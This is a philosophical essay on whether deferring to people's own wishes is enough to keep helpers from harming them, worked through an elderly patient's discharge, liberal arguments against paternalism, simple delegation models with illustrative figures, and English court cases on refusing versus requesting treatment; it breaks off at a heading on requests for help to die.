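# Is respect for autonomy enough to avoid harming the people one helps?

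## What does it mean to say that respecting autonomy is enough?

Respect for autonomy is the principle that people should govern their own lives by their own judgement and values, and that others should let them. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly treated it as a limit on what states, doctors and families may do to people for their own good. It could also serve as a safety rule for helpers. On this view, which we can call the sufficiency claim, help that follows what people want for their own lives will not harm them. If that were true, a helper could do without a theory of what makes a life go well, and without a full account of everything the person values. But "respect" and "harm" each have several meanings, and the claim is obviously true on some of them and doubtful on others.

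Suppose Ruth, who is 80, is in hospital after her second fall this year, which happened in her kitchen. She wants to go home, where she lives alone, but her doctor and her daughter both think she would be better off in a care home. Suppose also that Ruth has decision-making capacity, which means she can understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision. Doctors have tests for capacity, though the tests raise difficulties of their own.

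The doctor and the daughter could both promise to respect Ruth's autonomy and mean different things by it. The least demanding meaning is not interfering with her, for example by barring the ward door or hiding her keys. Lillehammer (2012), in *Autonomy, Value and the First Person*, calls this freedom from coercive interference "choice autonomy", and observes that respecting it partly means respecting someone's freedom to make a mistaken decision. Asking consent goes further, because it gives Ruth a say over what others do to her as well as what she does herself. The doctor may not start a treatment until she agrees and, as Lillehammer adds, she may normally refuse it even after agreeing.

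Doing what Ruth asks demands even more of a helper. She wants grab rails, a carer every morning, and a repeat prescription for the sleeping tablets that make her unsteady at night. A doctor who signs that prescription does much more than leave her alone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) derives both duties not to interfere and positive duties to support autonomy from the same respect for persons, so the word "respect" alone is not enough for him to decide whether to sign. "Deference" is a better word for the rule at issue, which is that the helper lets the recipient's wishes about her own life determine what the helper does. If Ruth wants her daughter to move in with her, deference to Ruth cannot settle that, because it also concerns her daughter's life.

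### Autonomy, paternalism and welfare

Autonomy, most simply, is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions philosophers set for it into two groups. Competency conditions cover rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires a person acts on be in some sense her own, which on the most influential view means that she can reflect on them and endorse them. The entry also reports that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings of the word: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a right.

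The sufficiency claim relies on autonomy as a right, so the helper should let Ruth decide even if she decides badly. Yet the usual reason for caring about this right is that we value the capacity for self-government. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, autonomy-centred theories value the opportunity to guide one's actions by critical reflection, which involves much more than acting on one's desires. A helper who caters to every passing wish is therefore not obviously respecting autonomy. Some people, such as young children and patients with advanced dementia, also have choices worth protecting without much capacity for self-government.

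If the doctor sends Ruth to the care home against her will and for her own good, he acts paternalistically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) sets out three conditions: the agent interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, he does so without that person's consent, and he does so only because he believes this will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. He need not use force. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, imagines exaggerating the dangers of smoking to a woman, Sally, so that she will not smoke. A doctor who inflated Ruth's odds of a third fall would be doing the same, replacing her weighting of safety against independence with his own.

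Soft paternalists allow interference only when a choice is not informed or voluntary enough. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can make him understand the danger, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about it. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

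Soft paternalism is fairly compatible with deference. Suppose the neighbour who found Ruth on the kitchen floor has since moved away, and Ruth has not heard. Delaying her discharge for an hour to tell her serves her wish to live safely at home, or at least lets her reconsider it. Hard paternalism does conflict with deference, because it would keep her from going home even once she knew.

The doctor's case rests on Ruth's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates what is good for a person from moral and aesthetic value. For example, giving money to charity may be morally good, but it is an open question whether it is good for the giver. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following a scheme that Derek Parfit published in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* quotes this scheme in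 order to dispute it.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and Jeremy Bentham measured both chiefly by how long they last and how intense they are. A hedonist would ask how much Ruth enjoys her garden, how frightened she is on the stairs, and how dull the care-home lounge is. Her wish to go home matters only as evidence about these things. On desire-satisfaction theories, the best life for her is the one that best fulfils her desires, so the wish counts in its own right, along with her other wishes. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for a person whether or not she wants them. Typical goods are friendship, knowledge and health. Autonomy can be on the list too, in which case overruling Ruth is bad for her in one respect even if everything else turns out as the doctor hopes, though the other goods may outweigh it.

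These theories disagree most sharply over things the person never learns. Suppose Ruth agrees to move into the care home on condition that nobody sells her house, and her daughter sells it the following week without telling her. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* contrasts R. M. Hare, who wanted to maximise the satisfaction of preferences, with the classical utilitarians, who cared about pleasant and unpleasant experience. On Hare's view the sale harms Ruth even if she never finds out, while on the classical view it harms her only if she does.

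### Harm and wrong

Harm involves a comparison. On the standard account, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a subject if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of it. (The "closest possible world" is the situation most like the real one except that the event is missing.) LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a notice of a paper by Adam Wingårdh, describes such accounts as dominant, although Wingårdh objects to them.

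Suppose Ruth goes home and breaks her wrist in March. The fracture is a harm in one respect, but that doesn't settle whether the discharge harmed her overall. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal and may be better off overall for having scored. Let W(home) be how well the rest of Ruth's life goes after the discharge, fracture included, and W(care) how well it would have gone in the care home, where she might also have fallen. The discharge harmed her overall, compared with the care home, if and only if W(home) is less than W(care). Nobody observes both quantities, which is one reason families can argue about such decisions for years.

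The inequality leaves open what W measures, and some philosophers consider the account's neutrality between theories of welfare a merit. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is illusory. Whether or not it is, anyone assessing deference has to give it up, because the verdict on Ruth's discharge can depend on the theory of welfare used.

We also need to specify the baseline for measuring harm. One proposal is to compare what an agent did with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. On that baseline, a doctor who merely steps aside cannot harm Ruth, so part of the sufficiency claim is true by definition, regardless of the evidence about old people and stairs. Comparing deference with what the helper could have done instead is more informative, but it awkwardly counts a withheld benefit as a harm even where nobody expected the helper to provide it. That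 seems tolerable when the helper has already undertaken to look after Ruth.

Feinberg (1986) needed a narrower notion of harm in *Harm to Self* because he was writing about what the state may make criminal. He distinguishes harm as a setback to a person's interests from harm as a wrong, which violates her rights, and for his purposes counts only what is both. Either can occur without the other. If the doctor and the daughter get Ruth into the care home by telling her it is for a fortnight's convalescence, and she flourishes there, they have wronged her without leaving her worse off. If she goes home by her own informed choice and breaks a hip, she has suffered a serious setback, but nobody has wronged her. Feinberg calls such a setback a "non-wrongful harm".

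This view draws on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that whoever consents suffers no wrong. The consent must be genuine, and Feinberg devotes four chapters to what can invalidate it: coercive force, coercive offers, defective belief and incapacity. Not everyone accepts the maxim as it stands. The law does not let consent excuse certain forms of assault, and *Consent to Harm* (2009) considers whether violations of dignity are harms to which no one can consent.

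Even at full strength, though, the maxim concerns only wrongs. Ruth's consent gives the doctor who deferred to her a good reply to the charge that he violated her rights, but it does not heal her hip, and so far he has no reply to the charge that he left her worse off. This is easy to miss if the sufficiency claim uses "harm" in Feinberg's combined sense. In that sense there is no harm without a wrong, so valid consent clears the doctor of harming her simply because of how the word is defined.

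A simple desire theory also makes it true by definition that respecting autonomy is enough to avoid harm. If Ruth's welfare is just the satisfaction of whatever she now says she most wants, then giving it to her raises her welfare, and deferring to her cannot harm her. No fall, however bad, could count as evidence against the claim, so it gives a worried daughter no useful information.

Desire theorists have their own reasons to reject so simple a view. Parfit's version counts desires across a whole life, and getting what Ruth wants in January may prevent her from getting what she wants in June. She also wants more than one thing at a time, both to be at home and never again to lie on the kitchen floor all night. What she says she wants may depend on her belief that the neighbour still checks on her. These complications make the desire theory more credible, but they also reopen a gap between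 what Ruth says she wants and what is good for her, so deferring to her can do harm.

### Four versions of the claim

The remaining question is how much harm deference prevents. In the versions below, "harm" means leaving the recipient worse off through what the helper does or declines to do. It doesn't include harm from unrelated causes, such as influenza.

1. The all-harm version: a helper who defers does the recipient no harm of any size.
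2. The grave-harm version: a helper who defers may leave the recipient somewhat worse off, but does no grave or irreversible harm.
3. The as-bad-as-death version: a helper who defers does not bring about an outcome that the recipient would think as bad as death.
4. The comparative version: deferring does less harm than the other ways of helping that are actually available.

The as-bad-as-death version comes from a 2023 exchange between two researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano asked whether a powerful helper trying to be kind to a weaker species would inflict an outcome which that species "considers as bad as death". On this version, the recipient decides what counts as that bad. Ruth might say she would rather die than live in a care home, while her doctor would not consider the move a grave harm. She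 might also think another year at home was worth a broken hip.

Evidence can therefore refute one version without refuting another. Suppose Ruth spends a lonely and miserable winter at home that she would have spent cheerfully in the care home. The all-harm version allows no exceptions, so one such winter refutes it, but it doesn't refute the grave-harm version. If she breaks her hip and never walks again, and the care home would have spared her that and left her much better off overall, the grave-harm version is false too. The as-bad-as-death version is refuted only if Ruth herself considers her new condition as bad as death.

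No single outcome can settle the comparative version, because it concerns a general way of helping, whose results must be compared with those of alternatives such as acting on one's own judgement of people's welfare or first working out everything they value. If a hundred patients like Ruth go home and twenty suffer serious harm that a care home would have prevented, that refutes the grave-harm version. But if doctors cannot tell in advance which twenty will be harmed, they can protect them only by overruling all hundred, and whatever the other eighty would lose counts against doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about state paternalism. If such paternalism almost always does more harm than good, and nobody can pick out the exceptions, then a rule consequentialist, who judges rules by their results, should not have a rule that permits it.

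The comparative version can also be false when the grave-harm version is true. Deferring to people's choices might never lead to disaster but still leave them worse off than they would be with a well-informed helper who prevented many small mistakes.

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes two liberal arguments against paternalism. The first is that permitting paternalism as a policy tends in the long run to do more harm than good, or at least less good than strictly refusing it. If so, this supports the comparative version, at least against hard paternalism. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are bad. Such a right is a reason for deference, but it supports none of the four versions. Someone can consistently believe that the doctor must let Ruth go home and that she will be worse off for it.

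## Why would following people's own wishes keep them from harm?

Having a right to decide doesn't make Ruth's decision good for her. Every version of the claim that respecting autonomy is enough to avoid harm therefore needs some other link between what people want for their own lives and what is good for them. The best-known link is what philosophers call the best-judge argument, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

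### The best-judge argument

Mill relies on two facts, that each person cares most about their own well-being and that they know most about it. People who aren't strongly attached to Ruth care very little about how her life goes. She also knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be false, and even when these are true, outsiders are as likely as not to misapply them to an individual. Ruth's doctor may know how often women of 80 with two recent falls go on to break a hip, but he doesn't know how she gets round her kitchen at night or how unhappy evenings in a care-home lounge would make her.

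Mill applies this conclusion only to adults of ordinary understanding, and only where their conduct concerns themselves. He wants people to advise and warn one another, even when the advice is unwelcome, so long as the person concerned remains the final judge. The doctor may argue with Ruth for an hour but may not compel her, because Mill thinks that letting others constrain people for their own good does far more damage than all the mistakes people make when they reject advice. Later in *On Liberty* he adds what he considers the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct, which is that the public will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. Majorities often follow their own tastes and ignore the convenience of the people they restrain.

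This argument concerns laws and public opinion, and it is weaker against a helper at the bedside. Ruth's daughter has the strong personal attachment for which Mill made an exception. The doctor has examined Ruth and talked to her, so he isn't looking at her case merely from outside. Even if Ruth judges better than a distant majority, she may not judge better than her daughter or her doctor.

Gerald Dworkin makes a more general objection in his essay *Paternalism* (1972). In his reconstruction, Mill reasons that restraint is an evil, so whoever proposes it must justify it. Ruth's choice concerns only herself, so harm to others cannot justify restraining her. The only remaining justification is her own good, and Mill claims that compulsion either cannot promote it or does more harm than good in the attempt. Dworkin replies that this is a factual claim and is sometimes false. Preventing a man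 from selling himself into slavery, taking heroin or driving without a seat belt may be a lesser evil than letting him do it. Dworkin also reports H. L. A. Hart's complaint that Mill credits ordinary people with the psychology of a middle-aged man who knows what he wants and whose desires are fairly fixed. An argument from people's usual good judgement therefore supports at most a presumption against interfering, which Dworkin thinks is fairly weak.

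Mill made similar concessions when he wrote about government intervention in general. Dworkin quotes him as allowing "very large and conspicuous exceptions" to the rule that people judge their own interests best. One exception is when people try to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant time. Mill thought the presumption in favour of a person's own judgement was legitimate only where it rested on actual experience, especially present experience. Ruth has lived in her house for decades and has never lived in a care home. By Mill's test, we should trust her view of home more than her view of the care home, and her plans for next month more than an irrevocable decision about the rest of her life.

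Mill opposed paternalism absolutely in *On Liberty*, and Dworkin finds a separate argument for this in the book, that choosing one's own way of life is part of being an autonomous person and is good even if one chooses unwisely.

Feinberg distinguished the view that self-determination and a person's good always coincide from the view that they usually do, as Pope (2002) explains in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*. Respect for autonomy is enough to avoid all harm only if they always coincide, and Mill's facts about care and knowledge establish only that they usually do. They would always coincide if an autonomous person's aims determined what is best for her. On this view, if she autonomously declines insulin for her diabetes, insulin is not in her interest. Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, finds the view appealing but false, and argues that autonomous people can be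 mistaken about their own good even when it seems to depend only on their aims.

A presumption in favor of following people's wishes can still be worth having, and Dworkin and Pope both start from one. Dworkin would require the authorities to show exactly what harm they mean to prevent and how probable it is, and he would rather two people ruin themselves than one unjustly lose their liberty. Even Pope, who defends hard paternalism, accepts it only when there is strong evidence of significant harm, a high chance of success and no less restrictive alternative.

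### The argument from correction

Another argument for deference doesn't require Ruth to judge beforehand what will be good for her. She only needs to notice when something is going wrong and be able to stop it. Suppose her new carer arrives at six every morning, when Ruth is still asleep. Nobody, including Ruth, foresaw that she would mind. If the early visits lower her welfare by one unit a week, and she complains after two weeks to a helper who defers to her, she loses two units. A helper who believes that early rising is good for her might continue for three years, and she would lose 156 units.

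A helper who acts on his own judgement can also listen to complaints, but he is free to treat them as more evidence that Ruth doesn't know what is good for her, whereas a helper who defers to her has to act on them. This argument supports only a power to stop things, not deference to every request. Such a power would let Ruth end the six o'clock visits without giving her any say over what the doctor prescribes.

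Correction fails when the recipient cannot see the harm. If Ruth's sleeping tablets are slowly dulling her memory, she may never connect the two and so never complain. Correction also fails when harm comes late. Dworkin describes a smoker who knows the facts but discounts the danger because it is remote. Such a man may not complain until the damage is far advanced. And correction fails when harm is irreversible. If Ruth breaks her hip, she can object immediately, but that won't undo the injury. Dworkin suggests that rational people would accept some restrictions as a kind of insurance against their own choices when these are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. He requires all three features because a choice can be hard to undo, as taking up chess may be, without putting a whole way of life at risk.

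Correction therefore supports the comparative version of the sufficiency claim better than the grave-harm version. It works well for small, repeated, visible mistakes, but many grave harms don't come from mistakes of that kind. A helper can make correction work in more cases by keeping decisions reversible, for example by sending Ruth home for a month before anyone gives up her place at the care home. He also has to make it safe for her to complain. If she expects to lose the house after a third fall, she may keep the fall to herself.

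### A model of deferring and overriding

Economists who study delegation in firms ask a similar question, whether a boss should leave a decision to a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) traces this literature to Bengt Holmström's work of 1977 and 1984. The paper's basic set-up also applies to helpers, with one change. In a firm, the difference between the two is a conflict of interest. If a helper wants only the recipient's good, the difference is between what the recipient chooses and what is best for her.

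Ruth takes a painkiller for the ribs she bruised in her fall. The best daily dose for her is t milligrams. The doctor doesn't know t, because he can't feel her pain. His estimate of t has an average of 20 and a variance of s², so s is roughly how far off he would be if he prescribed 20. Ruth knows how much it hurts, so her choice rises and falls with t, but she tends to take slightly more than is good for her. She chooses t + b, where b is the excess. The harm from a dose of a milligrams is (a − t)², so an error of four milligrams is sixteen times as bad as an error of one.

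If the doctor defers, the harm is (t + b − t)², which is b². If he overrides her with no further information, he does best to prescribe the average, and the expected harm is s². Deference therefore does less harm on average whenever |b| is less than s. Mill's two claims correspond to the two sides of this inequality. If Ruth knows much more than the doctor, s is large, and if she cares about her own good and pursues it sensibly, b is small.

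The numbers from here on are made up for illustration. Let s = 4 and b = 3. The expected loss is then 9 if the doctor defers to Ruth and 16 if he overrides her. Even if he is quite sure that she takes three milligrams too much every day, he should still let her, because his own guess would be worse on average.

Now suppose a nurse watches Ruth for a day and estimates t with an error variance of 9. Simply adopting the nurse's figure would cost 9, the same as deferring. But the doctor can combine it with what he already knew, giving more weight to the more precise source. If both errors are normally distributed, the variance that remains is

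1 / (1/16 + 1/9) = 144/25 = 5.76.

Overriding is now better, at 5.76 against 9. The nurse's estimate doesn't need to be very accurate, since overriding is better whenever its error variance is below about 20.6. Mill's argument depends on the helper staying badly informed, which should worry anyone who relies on it alone.

The model's assumption that Ruth's choice follows t exactly also favors deferring to her. If she also makes random errors with variance r², the expected loss from deferring is b² + r². If she asks for 24 milligrams however bad the pain is, the expected loss is 16 + 4² = 32, and the doctor would do better to prescribe the average. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, similarly argues that delegating to employees is valuable only insofar as it uses their private information.

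A doctor might ask Ruth what she needs and then subtract three, but if she realises he is doing this, she will exaggerate. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in 1982. As Alonso and Matouschek explain, only coarse information can be communicated in this situation. Ruth can credibly convey that her pain lies within some range, but not where in that range. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares this kind of communication with handing over the decision entirely. It finds that the less informed party does better to hand over the decision as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to that party's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually makes things worse for whoever keeps it, unless the conflict is extreme. A doctor who says "you decide, but I may overrule you" may therefore be giving up some of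 what he hoped to learn.

But full deference isn't always best. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a boss who sets the permitted decisions and lets a subordinate choose among them. In their 2004 paper, they show that for small biases the best set usually has a ceiling. If nobody with ribs like Ruth's ever needs more than 28 milligrams, and she always adds three, then a request for 30 cannot be right, and the doctor loses nothing by capping the dose at 28. If the subordinate's bias is too large relative to how much circumstances vary, the boss may do better making what Alonso and Matouschek call an "ignorant but unbiased" decision.

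### What an average can hide

Deferring to patients can do less harm on average and still do grave harm to some of them. Suppose that nine patients in ten have b = 0 and the tenth has b = 10, and that the doctor can't tell which is which. Deferring to all of them causes an average loss of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 16 for overriding them with the average dose. A doctor who wants to minimize average harm should therefore defer, but one patient in ten will then lose 100.

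When the doctor overrides the patient, a loss of 100 or more occurs only if he is off by at least ten milligrams, or 2.5s. If his errors are normally distributed, that happens to about one patient in eighty. In this example, deference does less harm on average but about eight times as much grave harm. The comparative version of the sufficiency claim would therefore be true here if we measure average harm, but the grave-harm version would be false.

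The group's average bias of only one milligram is also misleading. A doctor who squared it would expect deference to cause a loss of 1 rather than 10. He needs to know how the errors are distributed. Loss grows with the square of the error, so a few people with large errors can account for almost all the harm.

If he could identify the tenth patient and override only her, the average loss would fall to 1.6, and only about one patient in eight hundred would lose 100 or more. So it matters a lot whether helpers can recognise the people whose choices will go badly wrong.

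Even for a doctor who cares most about avoiding grave harm, the case for overriding a patient depends on how wrong the doctor could be. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a boss who has no idea how likely various circumstances are and judges each rule by its worst result. In the model, the best decision lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the loss is the square of the error. Full delegation can be off by b at worst, a loss of b². A fixed decision at the midpoint can be off by as much as 1/2, a loss of 1/4. If those are the only options, the boss should delegate fully as long as b is no more than 1/2.

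In Ruth's case, suppose the best dose certainly lies between 12 and 28 milligrams. A fixed dose of 20 is then off by at most 8. If no patient's bias exceeds 8, deference does better in the worst case as well as on average, and even a very cautious doctor should prefer it. But one patient has a bias of 10 (b = 10), so a doctor who looked only at the worst case would give all ten patients the fixed dose, even though this does worse on average.

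He and colleagues show that randomising can improve on both rules. When b = 1/2, a boss can lower the worst expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16 by fixing the decision at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise letting the subordinate choose anything between 1/2 and 1. This guarantee about expected losses may suit a firm that makes many investments, but it is less reassuring to a patient who gets one draw and bears the whole loss if the result is bad.

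### What the model leaves out

So far, who decides has mattered only through the dose that results. If making the decision is itself worth something to Ruth, overriding her causes a further loss, v. After the nurse's report, the loss is 9 from deferring and 5.76 + v from overriding, so deferring is better again if v is more than 3.24. That seems a lot for a dose of painkiller, but it may be very little for a decision about where to live. Dessein and Holden (2021) describe experimental evidence that many people value decision rights for their own sake and will give up expected earnings to keep control. This shows that people want control, so on a desire theory, having it adds directly to their welfare. On a hedonist theory, whether it does depends on whether they enjoy it.

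The model also covers a single decision, while people often learn from repeated ones. Suppose Ruth starts with b = 5. The first time, deferring leads to a loss of 25 and overriding to a loss of 16, so the doctor should override if there is only one decision. But if her bias halves with each decision, the loss from her second choice is only 6.25. After two decisions, the total loss is 31.25 from deferring and 32 from overriding, and the gap widens with further decisions. This benefit disappears if Ruth's first mistake kills her. The doctor may also learn if he sees the results of his prescriptions, which would narrow the gap or reverse it.

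The assumption that the helper aims at exactly t is the most generous one, because real helpers have leanings of their own. A ward that is short of night staff may prefer its patients drowsy, and a daughter who wants to stop worrying may sincerely describe the care home as what her mother needs. If the helper leans by h milligrams, the loss from overriding after the nurse's report is 5.76 + h², so a lean of 1.8 milligrams in either direction is enough to cancel the advantage over deferring. Field evidence is needed to show how far helpers err in practice, but Dessein and Holden also report that people in experiments delegate substantially less than they should. A helper's own sense that he had better decide is therefore poor evidence that he should. Deliberate abuse is worse, because a helper who profits from the wrong dose has no reason to reduce h, and a patient whom he may overrule cannot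 make him reduce it.

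## Does respecting a refusal differ from doing what someone asks?

When Ruth tells her carer to stop coming at six in the morning, the carer can comply by staying away. When she asks her doctor for more sleeping tablets, he has to write a prescription to comply, and if she then falls in the night, he has helped cause the fall. Deference covers both wishes, since both concern Ruth's own life. But most people treat a refusal as binding and a request as something the helper may turn down. If they are right, a helper owes Ruth less than full deference, and she risks different harms than she would if the helper always deferred to her.

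### The Burke case

The best-known English ruling on this is the Court of Appeal's *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005). Leslie Burke, 45, used a wheelchair because of a degenerative brain condition that would eventually leave him unable to swallow and dependent on a tube for food and water. His mind would probably stay clear until he was close to death, so if doctors stopped the tube feeding, he would be aware of dying of thirst over two or three weeks. Burke had read guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, that made the consultant responsible for deciding whether to withdraw life-prolonging treatment, "taking account of the views of the patient". He feared a doctor would one day decide that his life was no longer worth living.

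In the High Court in 2004, Mr Justice Munby ruled for Burke. He declared that Burke's decision to have tube feeding settled that it was in his best interests, at least until he was comatose and about to die, and that a doctor unwilling to provide it must find one who would. Mason and Laurie, in *Personal Autonomy and the Right to Treatment*, recall wondering on first reading whether the judge had created a right to treatment with little regard for its cost. Cost is a reason to limit requests, but it is unrelated to harm to the person asking, so it can be set aside here.

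The Court of Appeal set aside all of Munby's declarations. It agreed that a competent patient has a paramount right to refuse treatment. A patient may decline a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if they do not want to die and almost certainly will without it, and a doctor who gives it anyway acts unlawfully. But the judges held that this right does not imply a general right to demand treatment. Any duty to treat must come from something other than the patient's demand.

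Burke still got the protection he wanted, and the Judicial Communications Office's *Judgment Summary* (2005) stressed that he had not lost. Once a hospital admits a patient, its staff have a duty to take reasonable steps to keep him alive, which normally include tube feeding. Burke's wish would "underscore" this duty, but the duty does not come from it. The judges added that a doctor who deliberately ended a competent patient's life by stopping tube feeding, despite the patient's request to live, would be guilty of murder.

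The source of the duty matters only when the patient's wish conflicts with the doctor's medical judgement. In the last days of life, tube feeding may no longer prolong life and may even shorten it. If a patient who was still competent asked for it then, and his doctor thought it would be bad for him, Munby would have let the patient's wish prevail. The Court of Appeal would not, although it thought such a conflict extremely unlikely. It also objected to equating a patient's wishes with his best interests. Equating them, as a simple desire theory does, makes the sufficiency claim true by definition.

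For treatment in general, the judges endorsed a procedure that the General Medical Council had proposed. The doctor decides which treatments would benefit the patient clinically overall, and explains their risks and benefits. The patient may accept one or refuse them all, for irrational reasons or for no reason. If he wants a different treatment, the doctor should discuss it and offer to arrange a second opinion, but need not provide it. The patient's choice is therefore limited to accepting or refusing what the doctor offers.

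### What a veto does to the amount of harm

Under this procedure a treatment goes ahead only if doctor and patient both approve of it. Suppose that of 100 possible treatments 50 would help and 50 would harm, that doctors misjudge one in ten of each kind, that patients misjudge one in five, and that their mistakes are independent. (These figures are invented.)

| Who must approve | Helpful treatments given | Harmful treatments given |
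|---|---|---|
| Patient only | 40 | 10 |
| Doctor only | 45 | 5 |
| Both | 36 | 1 |

Requiring both doctor and patient to approve a treatment prevents nine harmful treatments and loses four helpful ones, compared with giving patients whatever they ask for. Compared with leaving everything to the doctor, it prevents four harmful treatments but loses nine helpful ones, so it is the better rule only if a harmful treatment does more than 2.25 times as much damage as a helpful one does good. A cautious helper might well believe that it does. But patients who trust their doctors tend to repeat their doctors' mistakes, so their vetoes prevent less harm.

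The table also counts a lost benefit as small, but the loss of a lifesaving transfusion is not small. A doctor who respects a refusal and lets his patient die leaves her worse off if her life after a transfusion would have been good for her, even though he only withheld treatment. Refusals therefore threaten the grave-harm version of the sufficiency claim just as requests do.

### What consent is for

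If a veto does not reliably prevent harm, it needs another justification, and the usual one is consent. *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics* quotes a well-known list of things that consent can do, such as turning a kidnapping into a Sunday drive. In each example, consent makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong, but it doesn't oblige anyone to go ahead. If Ruth agrees to a drive, her nephew may take her out, but he can also stay at home. The idea of consent therefore already includes the asymmetry between refusing and requesting. The article adds, though, that there is no agreed account of why informed consent matters morally.

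Medical ethicists have tended to hold that autonomous choices deserve respect in themselves and that consent procedures are the best way to respect them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects both claims. She thinks the procedures serve only to prevent deception and coercion. If she is right, this explains why a doctor may turn down a request. When he tells Ruth honestly that he won't prescribe more tablets, he neither deceives nor coerces her, and the fact that her request was autonomous gives him no further reason to grant it.

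O'Neill grounds this in Kant's idea of what she calls principled autonomy, which concerns the principles a person could will as laws for everyone and has very little to do with getting one's own way. Wilson (2007), in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, finds her criticism of medical ethics convincing but argues that her replacement fails because we cannot derive the wrongness of coercion from principled autonomy. He prefers to start from respect for persons as ends in themselves and a liberal commitment to letting individuals make certain kinds of decisions for themselves.

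Much then depends on which category a decision belongs to. Ruth plainly has the right to decide whether a surgeon may cut her open, but not to decide alone what her doctor prescribes. Many of the things people want from helpers fall between these two cases.

### Help with something risky

Suppose George lives in the care home that Ruth's doctor has in mind for her. Since his stroke he has had trouble swallowing, and a therapist has advised puréed food. George understands that he could choke to death, but he wants toast and marmalade anyway. He can no longer use his hands, so someone would have to feed it to him.

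Nobody may force the purée on George. If he could still lift a slice of toast, taking away his plate would interfere with him, so a helper who respected only refusals would have to let him eat. Because he can't lift it, he has to ask to be fed, and the same helper could decline. This is an uncomfortable result for anyone who thinks that refusals deserve respect and requests don't, since on that view, the more disabled George is, the fewer of his choices others must respect.

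English judges have considered a case close to George's. A man asked the court to declare that it was unlawful to refuse to let him choose his diet, and that staff could lawfully follow his food choices. The first judge declined to make either declaration. He observed that the law could not compel medical professionals to give treatment they believed to be against a patient's clinical needs, and that a court should not decide in advance whether someone would be committing a crime. The Court of Appeal (2023) upheld his decision. A home that refused George's request would probably be on safe legal ground.

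Whether refusing George toast respects him may depend on the carer's reason. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, argues that someone can act paternalistically without coercing or restraining anyone. It is enough to substitute your judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly theirs, because you think yours is better. By this standard, a carer who refuses because toast is bad for George is being paternalistic, but one who refuses because she couldn't bear to have choked him is not, since she is deciding what she herself will do. Shiffrin defends judges who refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts in a similar way. Critics accuse these judges of protecting people from their own bad bargains, but a judge may simply be unwilling to help one person exploit another.

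George goes without his toast either way. Shiffrin's distinction helps show whether the carer has wronged him, but not whether she has left him worse off. The distinction is also easy to abuse, because a carer who thinks George is a fool can always say she is only following her conscience.

Valdman (2007) argues in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences* that the state has a prima facie obligation (one that other considerations can outweigh) to help its citizens satisfy their autonomous preferences, because doing so is part of respecting them as persons. This would make George's request harder to refuse. If the local council runs his home, it would have to look for a way to give him the toast, perhaps by cutting it into smaller pieces or finding a willing carer who knows how to clear an airway. Valdman thinks that individuals also have a moral reason to respect one another's autonomous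 preferences, but he leaves open whether it amounts to an obligation, so a particular carer might still be free to decline. Because he doesn't base the state's obligation on well-being, George would have a claim to the toast even if it were bad for him, so having that claim doesn't show that the toast is safe.

Chappell argues in *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences* that valuing autonomy does not explain why refusals should outrank requests. He uses the case in which pushing a large man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people on the track. People often say that respect for autonomy forbids the push, because the man should decide what happens to his body. But the five have wishes about their bodies too. If autonomy is valuable because it lets people live the lives they want, pushing him lets five people do so instead of one. Those who appeal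 to autonomy against the push have already assumed that rights against interference matter more than rights to help.

Chappell thinks people should have a right not to be killed or used without their permission, but his reasons are practical. Such rights are much easier to satisfy than rights to have things go as one wishes, and wide powers to make demands would give people too much control over one another. Applied to George, the argument implies that his wish to eat toast is as much about his own life as his wish not to eat purée, and that withholding toast can frustrate his autonomy as badly as imposing purée.

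A defender of the usual ranking can reply that the carer has a life too, which includes what she does with her hands. This seems right, and Chappell can accept it, because he gives weight to everyone's wishes about their own lives. But the reply gives only unwilling helpers a reason to refuse. If a carer is happy to feed George his toast, neither her autonomy nor his gives her a reason to hesitate. Her only reason is that he might choke, and to weigh that she needs to know how likely it is and how much his breakfast matters to him. Deferring to all of George's wishes exposes him to the risk of choking, and deferring only to his refusals may leave him with years of purée, so neither rule guarantees that he comes to no harm.

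### When the request is for help to die

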